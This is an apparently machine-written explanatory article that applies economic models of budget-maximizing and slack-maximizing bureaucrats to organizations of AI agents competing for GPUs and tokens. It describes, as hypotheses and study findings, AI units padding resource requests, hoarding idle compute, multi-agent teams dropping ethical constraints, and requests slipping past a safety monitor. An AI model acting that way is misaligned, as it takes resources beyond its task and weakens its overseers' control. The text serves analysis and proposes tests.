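# Budget maximization, organizational slack and resource hoarding in organizations run by AI agents

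## Organizations built from AI units and how they obtain resources

Budget maximization, organizational slack and hoarding are ideas from economics and organization theory that help explain why a ministry, firm or department may hold more money, staff and equipment than its work requires. Organizational slack is whatever an organization holds beyond the minimum needed for its current output. One proposed cause is budget maximization, as in the economic model of a bureaucrat who seeks the largest budget the legislature will grant. The excess may be hoarded, meaning that its holder keeps resources that are idle or of little use to it while others could use them.

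These theories concern human officials and managers. Some companies now run organizations in which AI agents do much of the work, and these organizations must also divide scarce resources, especially computing power, among their parts. Such an organization might accumulate far more than it needs for its work even if every request looked reasonable.

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An AI unit is one or more agents with an assigned task and resources inside an organization, like a department. A unit's sponsor is the person, body or system that grants it those resources.

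*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI Organization" as a system of language models in which the agents have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. The definition does not mention resources, and a footnote excludes systems in which agents compete for them. Studying hoarding requires a fourth condition, that the units hold separate allocations from a shared supply. Agents with a common goal can still draw on the same limited stock of chips.

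### How work, authority and resources pass between levels

Shen and colleagues built a small software team from AI agents. A project manager agent reads a document describing the product and the business goal, splits the job into sub-tasks and assigns them to coding agents through a ticketing system. The coding agents work on a shared codebase at the same time. Each asks another coding agent to approve its work, and they communicate with each other only through this approval process. The project manager is an orchestrating agent, or orchestrator, because it divides work and assigns it to other agents. In many systems the orchestrator also starts the agents it directs. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its task.

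Instructions pass down this structure and results pass back up. Authority also passes down, as permissions that determine which files an agent may change, which machines it may use, and whether it may start agents of its own. Resources often come with these permissions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which covers the company's use of its own Claude models, describes an engineer whose training jobs kept crashing. The engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause. The permission to use the cluster also gave Claude the computing resources for those tests. Similarly, a subagent draws on whatever resources its parent may use unless someone sets a separate limit.

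In a larger example from the same account, Anthropic asked a group of agents to research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule but left the design of every experiment to the agents. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. To judge whether that sum contained slack, a sponsor would have to know the lowest cost at which the agents could have reached the same result, and sponsors seldom know that about work nobody has done before.

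An orchestrating agent is both a unit and a sponsor, because it requests resources from its own sponsor and grants them to its subagents. A human may approve one allocation at the top and never see the dozens of smaller grants that follow.

### Compute, GPUs, tokens and headcount

Compute means computing capacity. The word can refer to a stock (the chips an organization owns or rents) or a flow (the hours those chips run). Most compute for AI comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, so a token budget is in effect a sum of money for running a model.

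A unit can hoard its claim on a chip or an unspent allowance of tokens or money, which are stocks. GPU time is a flow that no unit can store, so an hour that nobody uses is lost.

Headcount is harder to carry over from human organizations, where it is a fair guide to cost because each employee draws a salary and works a roughly fixed week. An AI agent is a running session of a model, with its own instructions and history, and thousands of agents can run on the same model. A single GPU may serve many agents, while one agent that launches a training job may tie up hundreds of GPUs. Counting the agents running at a given moment, the agents started over a month, or the hours they ran would give three different numbers, none of which measures the resources the agents hold.

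The closest equivalent of headcount is the number of agents running at one time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives this number, along with figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. In August, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering work on what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the company's "most-used internal platform".

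Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. Assuming all of those came from the same platform's thirty thousand agents, each agent averaged about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace leaves room for a good deal of waiting for programs to finish or people to answer, so thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to thirty thousand busy employees.

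Hours have the same weakness. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the company's research organizations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), cautions that these are hours of computation and tool use, which don't prove that the agents did useful work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for a human. A waiting agent hoards resources only if it holds something that others could use in the meantime, such as a reserved GPU.

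### Organizations compared with single agents

The agent count measures only the scale of one deployment. A comparison by Shen and colleagues is useful for understanding how organizations of agents behave, though it concerns ethics rather than resources. In 12 scenarios, they gave the same jobs to single agents and to organizations built from the same model. In ten of these, an AI consultancy worked on a client's business problem, and each scenario was modeled on conduct that a United States federal agency had penalized. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market and better margins, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two scenarios were software jobs. One involved a news recommender for which false stories draw more views, and the other a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment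 costs eight times as much as discharge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher on average than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics, defined as adherence to the developer's published rules of behavior. In the consultancy scenarios, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found a smaller gap in the same direction.

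The result does not hold for every model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis scenarios but did not shrink for the news recommender. The OpenAI models in the study showed differences in only some scenarios. All of these models are older than the ones Anthropic's agents now run on, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that when a manager agent split up a task, constraints it did not write into the sub-tasks tended to get lost. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow one, such as financial projections or web search, did their part without raising any. Some agents stopped emailing colleagues who objected. A limit on total spending also applies to the whole job, so it could plausibly get lost in the same way, with each subagent using what its own part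 seems to require.

That is a conjecture, and one of the study's own results complicates it. In the sepsis task, where the written goal was low cost, the organizations found most of the cheapest policies, though with more missed cases. The study is therefore not evidence that organizations of agents are extravagant, since they pursued what the task description rewarded. Cost here also meant the cost of treating patients, not the compute the agents used. Neither this study nor Anthropic's agent count measures hoarding.

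### Twenty-five units and one pool

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. Suppose that 25 AI units share one pool of GPUs. Each unit needs 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 from week to week. If weekly need is normally distributed, a unit needs between 80 and 120 GPUs in about two weeks out of three, and more than 140 in roughly one week a year. The whole organization needs 2,500 GPUs on average. Now suppose that one unit has obtained 140.

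If the unit runs all 140 on work whose results somebody wants, that is high use, and the only problem is the bill. Anthropic is a real example. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing for its stock-market listing valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay, and from April 2026 that value exceeded the monthly cost of its staff, excluding pay in shares. The comparison shows that the company uses a great deal of AI, but not how much of that use was worthwhile.

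Waste is use that yields too little, as when all 140 GPUs are busy but 40 of them run experiments that nobody will look at. It can be hard to spot, because duplicated work is not always wasted. In the software team of Shen and colleagues, several agents sometimes attempted the same task in different ways, which let the organization explore more solutions. Someone who looks only at the rise in compute could also mistake useful work for waste. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for jobs that would not otherwise have been done, such as long-deferred repairs. One batch of over 800 fixes cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

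A unit pads a request when it expects to need 100 GPUs but deliberately asks for 140, perhaps because it expects the sponsor to cut whatever it asks for. A unit that asks for 140 to get through its worst weeks is adding a safety margin, which is an honest allowance for uncertainty. The two requests look the same, so telling them apart requires knowing what the unit expected when it asked.

A unit hoards when it keeps resources it was granted but isn't using, while another unit could use them. For example, a unit granted 140 GPUs may use 100 in an ordinary week and keep the other 40 idle while another unit waits for capacity. If no other unit could use the 40, they would be slack but not a hoard. Hoarding can begin with an honest request, since a unit that needed 140 GPUs in March may still have them in June, when it no longer needs them all.

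Accumulation occurs at the level of the whole organization, when its holdings grow faster than its work requires. For example, an organization has accumulated if its pool grows from 2,500 GPUs to 3,500 while it produces the same output and faces no greater uncertainty. Units can hoard without the organization accumulating if the pool has a fixed size, in which case the GPUs one unit leaves idle delay another unit's work. The organization can also accumulate when no unit hoards, if a central purchaser buys far too much.

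### From one request to a larger organization

The claim to examine is that these local events can add up to growth of the whole. In the example it runs as follows:

1. Each unit requests 140 GPUs, for reasons that make sense from where it stands.
2. The sponsor cannot cheaply check what the unit needs, finds the request plausible and grants it.
3. In ordinary weeks the unit keeps the surplus, since giving it back brings no benefit and getting it again may take time.
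4. The 25 units now hold 3,500 GPUs against an average need of 2,500. A new project finds nothing free, and the organization buys more GPUs when it could have moved idle ones. The larger total becomes the starting point for the next round.

None of these steps requires an agent to want power or even to misstate its needs. But each step can fail. A sponsor with good records of past use may refuse the request. The software that runs the cluster may take back idle GPUs within minutes. The organization may have no money to buy more, in which case requests wait in a queue, and the organization as a whole can grow only if the supply can expand.

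The second step currently looks like the easiest to satisfy because human attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues identify it as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. People that short of time are unlikely to check whether each agent still needs the resources it used last month. Anthropic screens every agent action before it runs, and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. But the screening is for dangerous actions and doesn't check whether a unit's allocation still fits its work, so a request for 40 more GPUs would probably pass.

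There is evidence of both money and motive for the fourth step. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and that the company believes the compute it devotes to internal use compounds its gains. A sponsor that believes this has good reason to approve requests for more compute. The published figures don't show whether the work required all of this growth or whether some of it was surplus. They value what the company used, not what it held. The accompanying output figure, code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 average, has a different starting date and measures only volume. A test for accumulation would need data on holdings, use and useful output from the same months.

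## Models in which a unit maximizes its budget or its slack

The best-known economic model of bureaucracy assumes that officials want the largest budget they can get, whereas in the example of the 25 units, no unit had to want more than it needed. William Niskanen introduced the model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Other economists soon objected that officials would want slack more than a large budget. A unit that maximizes its budget does too much work at the lowest possible cost, while one that maximizes its slack does the right amount of work but charges too much for it.

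### A whole output for a whole budget

Niskanen's model defines a bureau by its head's goal and by how it is financed. The head maximizes the total budget, provided that it covers the minimum cost of the output. The bureau exchanges its entire output for a total budget, whereas a firm sells each item at a price. His example of a pure bureau was the US Department of Defense. The Post Office was a mixed case because it sells part of its output by the piece.

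Niskanen listed several things an official might want, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power and an easier time running the bureau, and argued that all of them rise with the total budget. The motive need not be selfish, since an official who wants to serve the public good also needs money to make changes. He offered thin evidence, observing that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

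A bureau that exchanges its whole output for a whole budget has the power of a monopolist who can make an all-or-nothing offer. A buyer who pays one price for every item usually gets most of them for less than they are worth to him. Economists call this gain the consumer surplus, and an all-or-nothing offer lets the seller take it. Conybeare (1984) explains in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the effect is the same as charging the sponsor the full value of each successive unit of output.

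The offer works only if the sponsor doesn't know what a smaller job would cost. According to David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the model implies that the bureau finds the largest output it can produce for slightly less than the legislature thinks it is worth, then exaggerates the cost of producing anything less.

### Deriving the three outputs

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, set out the algebra of the 1971 version. Let Q be the output, B the most the sponsor would pay for it, and C the lowest cost of producing it:

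B = aQ − bQ²

C = cQ + dQ²

All four constants are positive. The value of one more unit of output, a − 2bQ, falls as output grows, while its cost, c + 2dQ, rises. The sponsor knows B, and only the bureau knows C.

Output is efficient when the next unit is worth exactly what it costs. Setting a − 2bQ equal to c + 2dQ gives

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

A budget maximizer goes further. It adds output as long as the sponsor will pay anything more for it and the total budget still covers the total cost. The budget just covers the cost when aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², which gives

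Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This budget-constrained output is exactly twice the efficient one. If costs are low, however, the bureau reaches a different limit first. The sponsor's willingness to pay peaks at

Q = a / 2b

where one more unit is worth nothing to the sponsor. A bureau that stops there is demand-constrained. The budget maximizer produces whichever of these two outputs is smaller.

Suppose an AI unit runs Q batches of software tests a month, and let a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, with money in dollars. The efficient output is 80/4, or 20 batches, which are worth $1,600 to the sponsor and cost $800. The budget maximizer runs 80/2, or 40 batches. The sponsor would pay the most for 50 batches, but that payment would be $2,500 and the batches would cost $3,500, so the unit cannot run that many.

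At 40 batches, the budget and the cost are both $2,400, so the unit spends its whole budget on testing. The first 20 batches are worth $800 more than they cost. The next 20 cost $1,600 and add only $800 of value, which cancels that gain. The fortieth batch costs about $100 and is worth about $20. The sponsor pays $2,400 for work it values at $2,400, so it is no better off than if the unit did not exist.

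Suppose that cheaper hardware halves the cost of every batch, so that c = 10 and d = 0.5. The unit could break even at 60 batches, but it stops at 50, where the sponsor's willingness to pay peaks. Its budget is $2,500 and its minimum cost is $1,750, so it has $750 more than it needs. The sponsor pays $100 more than it did before the cost fell. Niskanen wrote that in this region all a bureau wants of its costs is that they use up the budget. He expected new bureaus and those with rising costs to be careful with money, and older bureaus and those facing a rapid rise in demand to be careless.

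### Migué and Bélanger's objection

The economist Earl Thompson pointed out in a 1973 review that Niskanen's model implies a bureau wastes nothing in production as long as more output has any value to its sponsor, and becomes wasteful only when more output has none. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), Niskanen conceded that this did not fit what he and others observed of bureaucracies. David Weimer, a former student, recalls that Niskanen was bothered in his seminars that the most common case of his model contained overproduction but no inefficiency in how the work was done.

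Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that if every dollar goes into the promised output, nothing remains to pay for the perquisites that supposedly make a large budget attractive. An official can use only the discretionary budget, B − C, where B is what the sponsor pays and C is the minimum cost of the output it expects. In their model, the official values both this surplus and output.

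With the original numbers, a testing unit that cares only about the surplus chooses 20 batches, the efficient output, because B − C is largest there. The unit charges the full $1,600 that the sponsor would pay, does the work for $800 and keeps the other $800.

Civil service rules forbid government officials to take that money home, so, as Weimer explains, they take it as perks. These include an easier life, because they don't have to keep every worker and machine fully employed. In *Pension Fund Socialism*, Migué lists other forms that surplus takes in organizations without owners, among them fancier offices, generous expense accounts, fewer firings and excess quality. The equivalent in an AI unit might be a bank of reserved GPUs, or the freedom to rerun a failed job without finding out why it failed.

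Niskanen adopted the idea in his 1975 revision, but derived it from what the official personally receives. The official wants income and perquisites, and each of these depends on the bureau's output and its discretionary budget. Combining the equations gives

U = αQ^β (B − C)^γ

where U is the official's utility and α is a scaling constant. The exponent β measures how strongly the official's rewards respond to output, and γ how strongly they respond to the discretionary budget. The output that maximizes U is

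Q = [(β + γ) / (β + 2γ)] × [(a − c) / (b + d)]

The unit runs 20 batches if output brings no reward (β is zero) and 40, as in the original model, if the surplus brings no reward (γ is zero). Most officials would fall somewhere between. When β is twice γ, for example, the unit runs 30 batches and charges $2,100 for work it could do for $1,500, so it both overproduces and overcharges.

| What the unit maximizes | Batches | Budget | Minimum cost | Discretionary budget |
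|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary budget only | 20 | $1,600 | $800 | $800 |
| Both, with β = 2γ | 30 | $2,100 | $1,500 | $600 |
| Total budget | 40 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

An honest unit would run 20 batches for $800. The sponsor would then keep the $800 gain that it loses in every row of the table.

### How an auditor would tell them apart

The budget maximizer overproduces because the sponsor will raise the budget only in return for more work. It accepts a loss on the extra work because it has no use for the surplus that the loss consumes. A slack maximizer wants to keep that surplus, so it stops when another batch would cost more than it adds to the budget, and it overcharges for the batches it does run.

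An auditor would need to ask whether the unit could have done the same work for less, and whether the last part of the work was worth its cost. The budget maximizer passes the first test, because 40 batches really do cost $2,400. Niskanen stressed that a cost-effectiveness analysis would find no wasted resources in such a bureau. The auditor would find the problem only by asking whether the fortieth batch was worth its cost. The slack maximizer passes this second test, because its twentieth batch is worth what it costs to run, but it could have done the same work for $800 less.

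That $800 is hard to find. Conybeare, in his account of Migué and Bélanger, explains that the sponsor would see unspent money and probably claim it, so the unit keeps the surplus by turning it into higher costs. Its books then show a cost of $1,600 for 20 batches. According to Weimer, an official also has a reason to hide the surplus from the sponsor, since revealing the true cost would weaken the next budget request. The auditor has to estimate the minimum cost from knowledge of how the work is done, without the bureau's help. Niskanen added that the bureau may not know its own minimum cost, because it has no incentive to find out.

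In an AI organization, records of GPU use would therefore reveal a unit that maximizes slack if it leaves its surplus idle, but not if it uses the surplus for needless reruns. They also would not reveal a unit that maximizes its budget.

### Wyckoff's choice between slack and budget

In the revised model, the split between overproduction and overcharging depends on β and γ, which an outsider cannot observe directly. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, tried to predict the choice from the constraint that officials face. He derived that constraint from the sponsor's utility, which gives a relation between slack S and the total budget E:

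S = E − c × q(y − tE, u₀)

The cost of each unit of service is c, the sponsor's income is y, and its share of the tax bill is t. After paying for the bureau, the sponsor has y − tE left for everything else. How well off the sponsor would be without the bureau is u₀, and q is the smallest output that keeps the sponsor from closing the bureau. Slack is the part of the budget left after the bureau pays for that output.

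As the budget grows from zero, slack grows too, because at first the sponsor wants little output in return. But each further dollar leaves the sponsor with less for other purposes, so the sponsor demands more output to make up for it. Slack peaks and then falls, reaching zero at the largest budget the bureau can obtain. A slack maximizer chooses the budget at the peak, and a budget maximizer chooses the largest one. The testing unit faces a similar curve. Raising its budget from $1,600 to $2,100 reduces its slack by $200, and the last $300 of budget reduces it by a further $600.

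Wyckoff argued that this curve gets steeper as the sponsor grows richer, so that officials come to favor slack over budget. Because slack is a small part of the total, a sponsor can tolerate a given percentage increase in slack more easily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. For example, he said, it is much easier to raise the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by ten percent than to do the same for the Pentagon's budget. He noted that US national product had grown by 3.1% a year in real terms over four decades, while the relative cost of public services had risen by no more than 2.5%, and predicted that modern federal bureaucracies would be slack maximizers. He expected monitoring to reinforce this tendency, because sponsors would gain more from watching total output than from looking for slack.

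The proof requires that an official's relative taste for slack and budget stay the same as both increase. It also requires that the sponsor have no good substitute for the bureau, so Wyckoff excluded local government, whose residents can move to another town. His proof and his figures both assume the cost of the service is rising. The last two conditions may not hold for an AI unit, because its sponsor may be able to switch to another model or supplier and the cost of a task may be falling. The prediction therefore doesn't apply to AI units without a new argument, though the trade-off between slack and budget does.

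### What the results depend on

All of these models depend on private information about costs. A sponsor that knew the testing unit's cost curve would order 20 batches, pay $800 and keep the whole gain. Even partial knowledge helps. Stockfisch (1976) pointed out in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior* that outsiders who understand how a bureau produces its output can use that knowledge to cut its budget.

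The bureau must also be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare describes a reply, proposed by Thompson, that a sponsor could use without knowing the bureau's costs. The sponsor pays for every unit of output what the last unit is worth to it. If the testing unit offered 40 batches, it would receive only $20 for each, or $800 in all, far below its costs. Its budget would be largest, at $1,250, if it offered 25 batches, and the sponsor would then gain $625. The rule works less well against a slack maximizer, which would behave like an ordinary monopolist and cut its output to about 13 batches, below the efficient 20. The sponsor would still do better than under the all-or-nothing offer.

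The model also requires a passive sponsor. Miller and Moe found it odd that the legislature in the model reveals the most it would pay and lets the bureau choose. A real sponsor can investigate, bargain or buy elsewhere. Niskanen accepted in 1975 that an alternative supplier limits what a bureau can extract. If the sponsor could buy test batches elsewhere for $30 each, a testing unit that maximized only its slack would charge 20% more than its minimum cost, compared with 100% more in the original example.

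Finally, the models assume that the official's payoff rises with the budget or the slack. Niskanen suggested breaking this link by paying a bureau's most senior staff less when its budget for a given output went up. An AI agent has no salary to adjust and receives no perks such as office furnishings, so this assumption is the most doubtful one for AI units.

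## Bureau-shaping, tests of these models, and what an AI unit would maximize

Even among human officials, not everyone who could ask for a larger budget would gain from it. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy built a rival to Niskanen's model from this observation, beginning with *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985). He argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about how much money they control, and that many would rather run a small office that advises ministers than a large one that pays out benefits. Dunleavy used the term bureau-shaping for their efforts to redesign their organizations to fit these preferences.

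### Who gains from a larger budget

In Niskanen's model, a bureau does what its head wants. Dunleavy assumed that a bureau's policy emerges from the separate decisions of many officials, of whom the most senior have the most influence. A budget increase is then a collective good, because officials share in it whether or not they helped to win it. An official has reason to push for the increase only if

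P × G > A

where G is the official's own net gain from the increase, P is the probability that the official's effort decides the outcome, and A is the cost of the effort, which the official bears even if it fails. For example, an official who would gain $5,000 and has a 10% chance of deciding the matter should spend no more than $500 worth of effort on it.

Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, explain that this calculation differs by rank. Junior officials get most of the gains from a budget increase, while senior officials do most of the work of winning it. Senior officials also have other ways to improve their working lives.

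The calculation also depends on which budget grows. Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, sets out the four that Dunleavy distinguished, each of which includes the one before it:

- The core budget pays for the agency's own operations, such as salaries and rent.
- The bureau budget adds what the agency pays to the private sector, including contracts and welfare benefits.
- The program budget adds money that the agency is responsible for but that other public bodies administer.
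- The super-program budget adds what other bodies spend from their own resources under the agency's control.

The core budget pays for an official's staff and comforts, but governments and the public mostly scrutinize the program budget. The head of a pensions agency who wins a 10% rise in pensions therefore gets more scrutiny and perhaps no more staff. Dunleavy expected budget maximizing mainly in agencies whose core budget is most of their total budget, such as those that deliver a service themselves. He complained that Niskanen used "budget" to mean the bureau budget when explaining how agencies behave, but the program budget when explaining why the state grows.

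The distinction would matter in an audit of AI units. Suppose an orchestrator uses $50 of tokens a day, buys $200 of services from outside suppliers and passes $2,000 of compute to other units. Its core budget is $50, and its program budget is the total of $2,250. If it handed more of its work to other units, its core budget would shrink even if the organization's total spending rose.

### Tests of budget maximization

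McGuire published the first direct tests of Niskanen's model in 1981. The model implies that demand for public services will look elastic, meaning that when a service becomes cheaper, output grows enough to raise total spending. For the AI unit that runs software tests, halving its costs raised its budget from $2,400 to $2,500. The model also limits how a bureau's demand for labor can respond to wages. McGuire compared both predictions with existing research on governments and found support for neither.

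Elastic demand would not have proved the model right, because a well-informed sponsor may also buy much more of something when its price falls. For example, an AI company may spend more on compute as chips get cheaper even if it contains no budget maximizers.

Another approach is to ask officials what they want. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) compared the spending preferences of the US Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the federal civil service, with those of the public. The executives preferred less spending than the public in most broad categories, even in areas their own departments handled. This counts against the idea that senior officials are unusually eager for public spending. But the executives probably knew far more about current spending than the public did, and an official who wants less spending than the public may still want more than the department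 now has. Officials may also answer a survey differently from how they act in a budget negotiation.

The assumed link between budgets and pay is also weak. Niskanen's *A Reassessment* (1996) cites a 1989 study by Johnson and Libecap that found that officials' salaries depend only slightly on the size and growth of their bureau's budget.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (edited by Blais and Dion, 1991) looks for evidence of budget maximization in how officials vote, what they think about policy, and how bureaucracies fare under conservative governments. In the chapter *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet (1991) describes a study by Borcherding that related government growth to income, wealth and population. The study attributed only about half of the growth to rising public demand. Budget-maximizing officials could explain some of the other half, but it isn't evidence of them,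 because it includes the effects of everything the study left out.

### Tests of bureau-shaping in Australia and New Zealand

Dollery and Hamburger tested both models on the Australian federal government by comparing its bureaus in 1982–83 and 1991–92. Most bureaus should have grown if Niskanen was right, while under Dunleavy's model the government should have separated policy work from service delivery and created many small policy units. They measured size mainly by staff numbers because bureaus had begun charging one another for services, which distorted the budget figures.

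Total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030, although about three-quarters of the drop came from moving work to government corporations outside the budget. Among the bureaus that survived the decade, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest, average staff rose by 17%, from 317 to 371. Three of the government corporations replaced two large bureaus with 43% fewer staff, which suggests that the bureaus had a good deal of slack. Both findings give Niskanen some support.

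Dunleavy's model did worse. Only 15 of the 67 new bureaus clearly came from separating policy from delivery, and bureaus with a large core budget relative to their program budget grew no faster than others. Staff moved toward regulation, tax collection and welfare payments, as one might expect under the Labor governments of the period. Dollery and Hamburger concluded that both models overstate the power of officials.

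Shaw looked more closely at two New Zealand departments during a reform of welfare and employment services in the late 1990s. Contrary to the budget-maximizing model, senior officials at the Department of Social Welfare had long wanted to shed its operational work, and they pressed for the merger that let them do so. The department had 5,980 staff in June 1997, and the policy ministry that replaced it had fewer than 200 by late 1999.

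The Department of Labour fought the same reform. Its leaders feared that without the employment service, their policy staff would lose access to good information. The department was overruled, and 1,294 of its 2,196 staff moved to a new agency. Proof of bureau-shaping therefore requires evidence that a department's officials wanted it to shrink, not only that it shrank.

### When the bureau must name its costs first

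Miller and Moe argued that the sponsor's behavior matters more than the bureau's motive. In their model the sponsor pays a flat price for each unit of output, and the result depends on who reveals information first. A demand-revealing sponsor tells the bureau how much it would buy at each price, which has the same effect as Thompson's rule. A demand-concealing sponsor makes the bureau state how much it would supply at each price and then chooses.

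When the sponsor conceals its demand, a budget maximizer reveals its true average costs. At any given price, its budget is largest if it promises as much as it can deliver without a loss. The testing unit has an average cost of 20 + Q dollars per batch, so it would promise 20 batches at $40 each or 40 batches at $60 each. The sponsor then uses these promises to pick the quantity that is best for itself. It picks 20 batches for $800, which is the efficient result.

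A slack maximizer does not become honest in this way, because it offers to supply only up to the point where another batch costs as much as the price. But concealment still gives the sponsor a larger share of the gain. Applied to the testing unit, Miller and Moe's formulas give these results:

| Sponsor's demand | Unit maximizes | Batches | Budget | Sponsor's gain | Unit's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
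| Revealed | Budget | 25 | $1,250 | $625 | $125 |
| Concealed | Budget | 20 | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| Revealed | Slack | 13.3 | $978 | $178 | $533 |
| Concealed | Slack | 13.3 | $622 | $533 | $178 |

Competition between suppliers has a similar effect to concealment, because rival bids reveal costs.

One practical difficulty is that a flat price requires output that someone can count, so it suits test batches better than open-ended research. Another is that concealment becomes less effective over time, because each purchase reveals something about what the sponsor will pay. An AI unit that makes many small requests could learn this quickly from which ones the sponsor approves.

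Niskanen's result can return, depending on who oversees the bureau. Miller and Moe divided a legislature into three equal groups that each pay a third of the cost, and gave oversight to the group that values the service most. This committee needs the middle group's votes, but it can propose anything the middle group likes at least as well as having no service. If the committee reveals its demand and the groups differ as much as the model allows, the testing unit returns to 40 batches. The committee gains because the other groups pay two-thirds of the cost.

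By 1996 Niskanen had dropped the assumptions that the sponsor is passive and that officials maximize the total budget. He thought his years as a defense analyst might have misled him, since military officers can be promoted only within their own service and so have an unusually strong reason to want that service to grow. He now expected officials to maximize the discretionary budget, in which case production is normally wasteful and output may even be too low.

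He also came to believe that the sponsor shares responsibility for the waste. Legislators threaten closer oversight, and the bureau responds by spending part of its surplus on things the legislators want, such as jobs and contracts in particular places. Neither side then has much reason to eliminate the surplus. The original model still applies, as a special case, to officials devoted to their bureau's output, whom the economist Anthony Downs called zealots. Niskanen believed zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who prefer to spend the surplus differently.

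### What could replace salary and prestige

An AI unit has no salary or prestige to seek, so its requests must depend on something else. That might be the reward used in training, habits learned from human writing, a manager's instructions, or the way an organization chooses which unit designs to copy. These are all hypotheses, and they predict different behavior.

Dunleavy's collective-action problem may restrain agents less than it restrains people. A request may take an agent only a few hundred tokens, so the effort of advocacy (A) is close to zero. If every agent in the unit receives the unit's score, each one gets the full benefit (G) of a larger allocation. The expected gain, P × G, then exceeds A even when a request has little chance of success (P).

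Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an agent's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If extra compute raises the score and using it carries no penalty, training will favor agents that use a lot of it. A unit of such agents would resemble Niskanen's zealot. It would run experiments long after they had stopped being worth their cost, but would have no use for idle GPUs. If running out of compute halfway through a task earned a score of zero, training would instead favor keeping a reserve, as a slack maximizer does.

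To test this explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and subtract the cost of compute from only one copy's score. If the reward is responsible, the penalized copy should ask for less compute. Finding that an agent uses more compute on harder tasks would not be enough to confirm the explanation, since an efficient agent would do the same.

Language models also learn from human writing, including budget memos and advice on negotiating for money. A unit might pad its request because such requests usually contain padding. This would look like slack maximization, although the unit would gain nothing from the surplus. Padding out of habit should depend on how the task is worded. An evaluator could test this by presenting the same job, with the same scoring and limits, both as a department's annual budget request and as a call to a scheduling program. If the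 budget wording produced larger requests, habit would be the likely cause, especially if the model already behaved this way before reinforcement learning.

Training on human text could also give an AI unit a taste for interesting work, like that of Dunleavy's officials. An orchestrator with this taste would keep the planning and hand routine work to subagents, even when doing that work itself would be cheaper and score just as well. Delegation that saves money or improves results would not be evidence of the taste, because an orchestrator without it would also have good reasons to divide up a large job.

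A third possibility is that units request more resources because their manager tells them to. Suppose a manager agent's score depends on throughput, the number of tasks its units finish each day, while the whole organization pays for the compute. The manager is then in the position of Miller and Moe's high-demand committee, and will tell its units to request whatever keeps the work moving, even if the units themselves have no preference for resources. To test this, an evaluator could change the manager's score to tasks finished per dollar and leave the units as they are. If the units' requests fell, the manager's instructions were the cause, and the written instructions should show the change.

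Finally, accumulation could come from selection, without any unit changing its behavior. An organization might start with equal numbers of two unit designs, one that requests 100 GPUs and one that requests 140. At each review, it might copy designs in proportion to the GPUs they obtained, perhaps because units with more GPUs produce more and look more successful. After five reviews, 84% of the units would have the design that requests 140, and the average request would have risen from 120 GPUs to about 134.

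Niskanen allowed for a similar process in which people choose to work in organizations whose rewards suit them. Selection among AI units would look like budget maximization if the organization judged designs by total output, since a design that left its GPUs idle would produce less. Selection would favor slack if designs with spare capacity failed less often and the organization dropped any design that failed. The process would be visible in records of each design's requests, because the average request would rise while each design's requests stayed the same size. If the organization switched to choosing designs by output per GPU, a design that used more GPUs would spread only if its output rose more than proportionally.

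## How slack builds up without anyone seeking it

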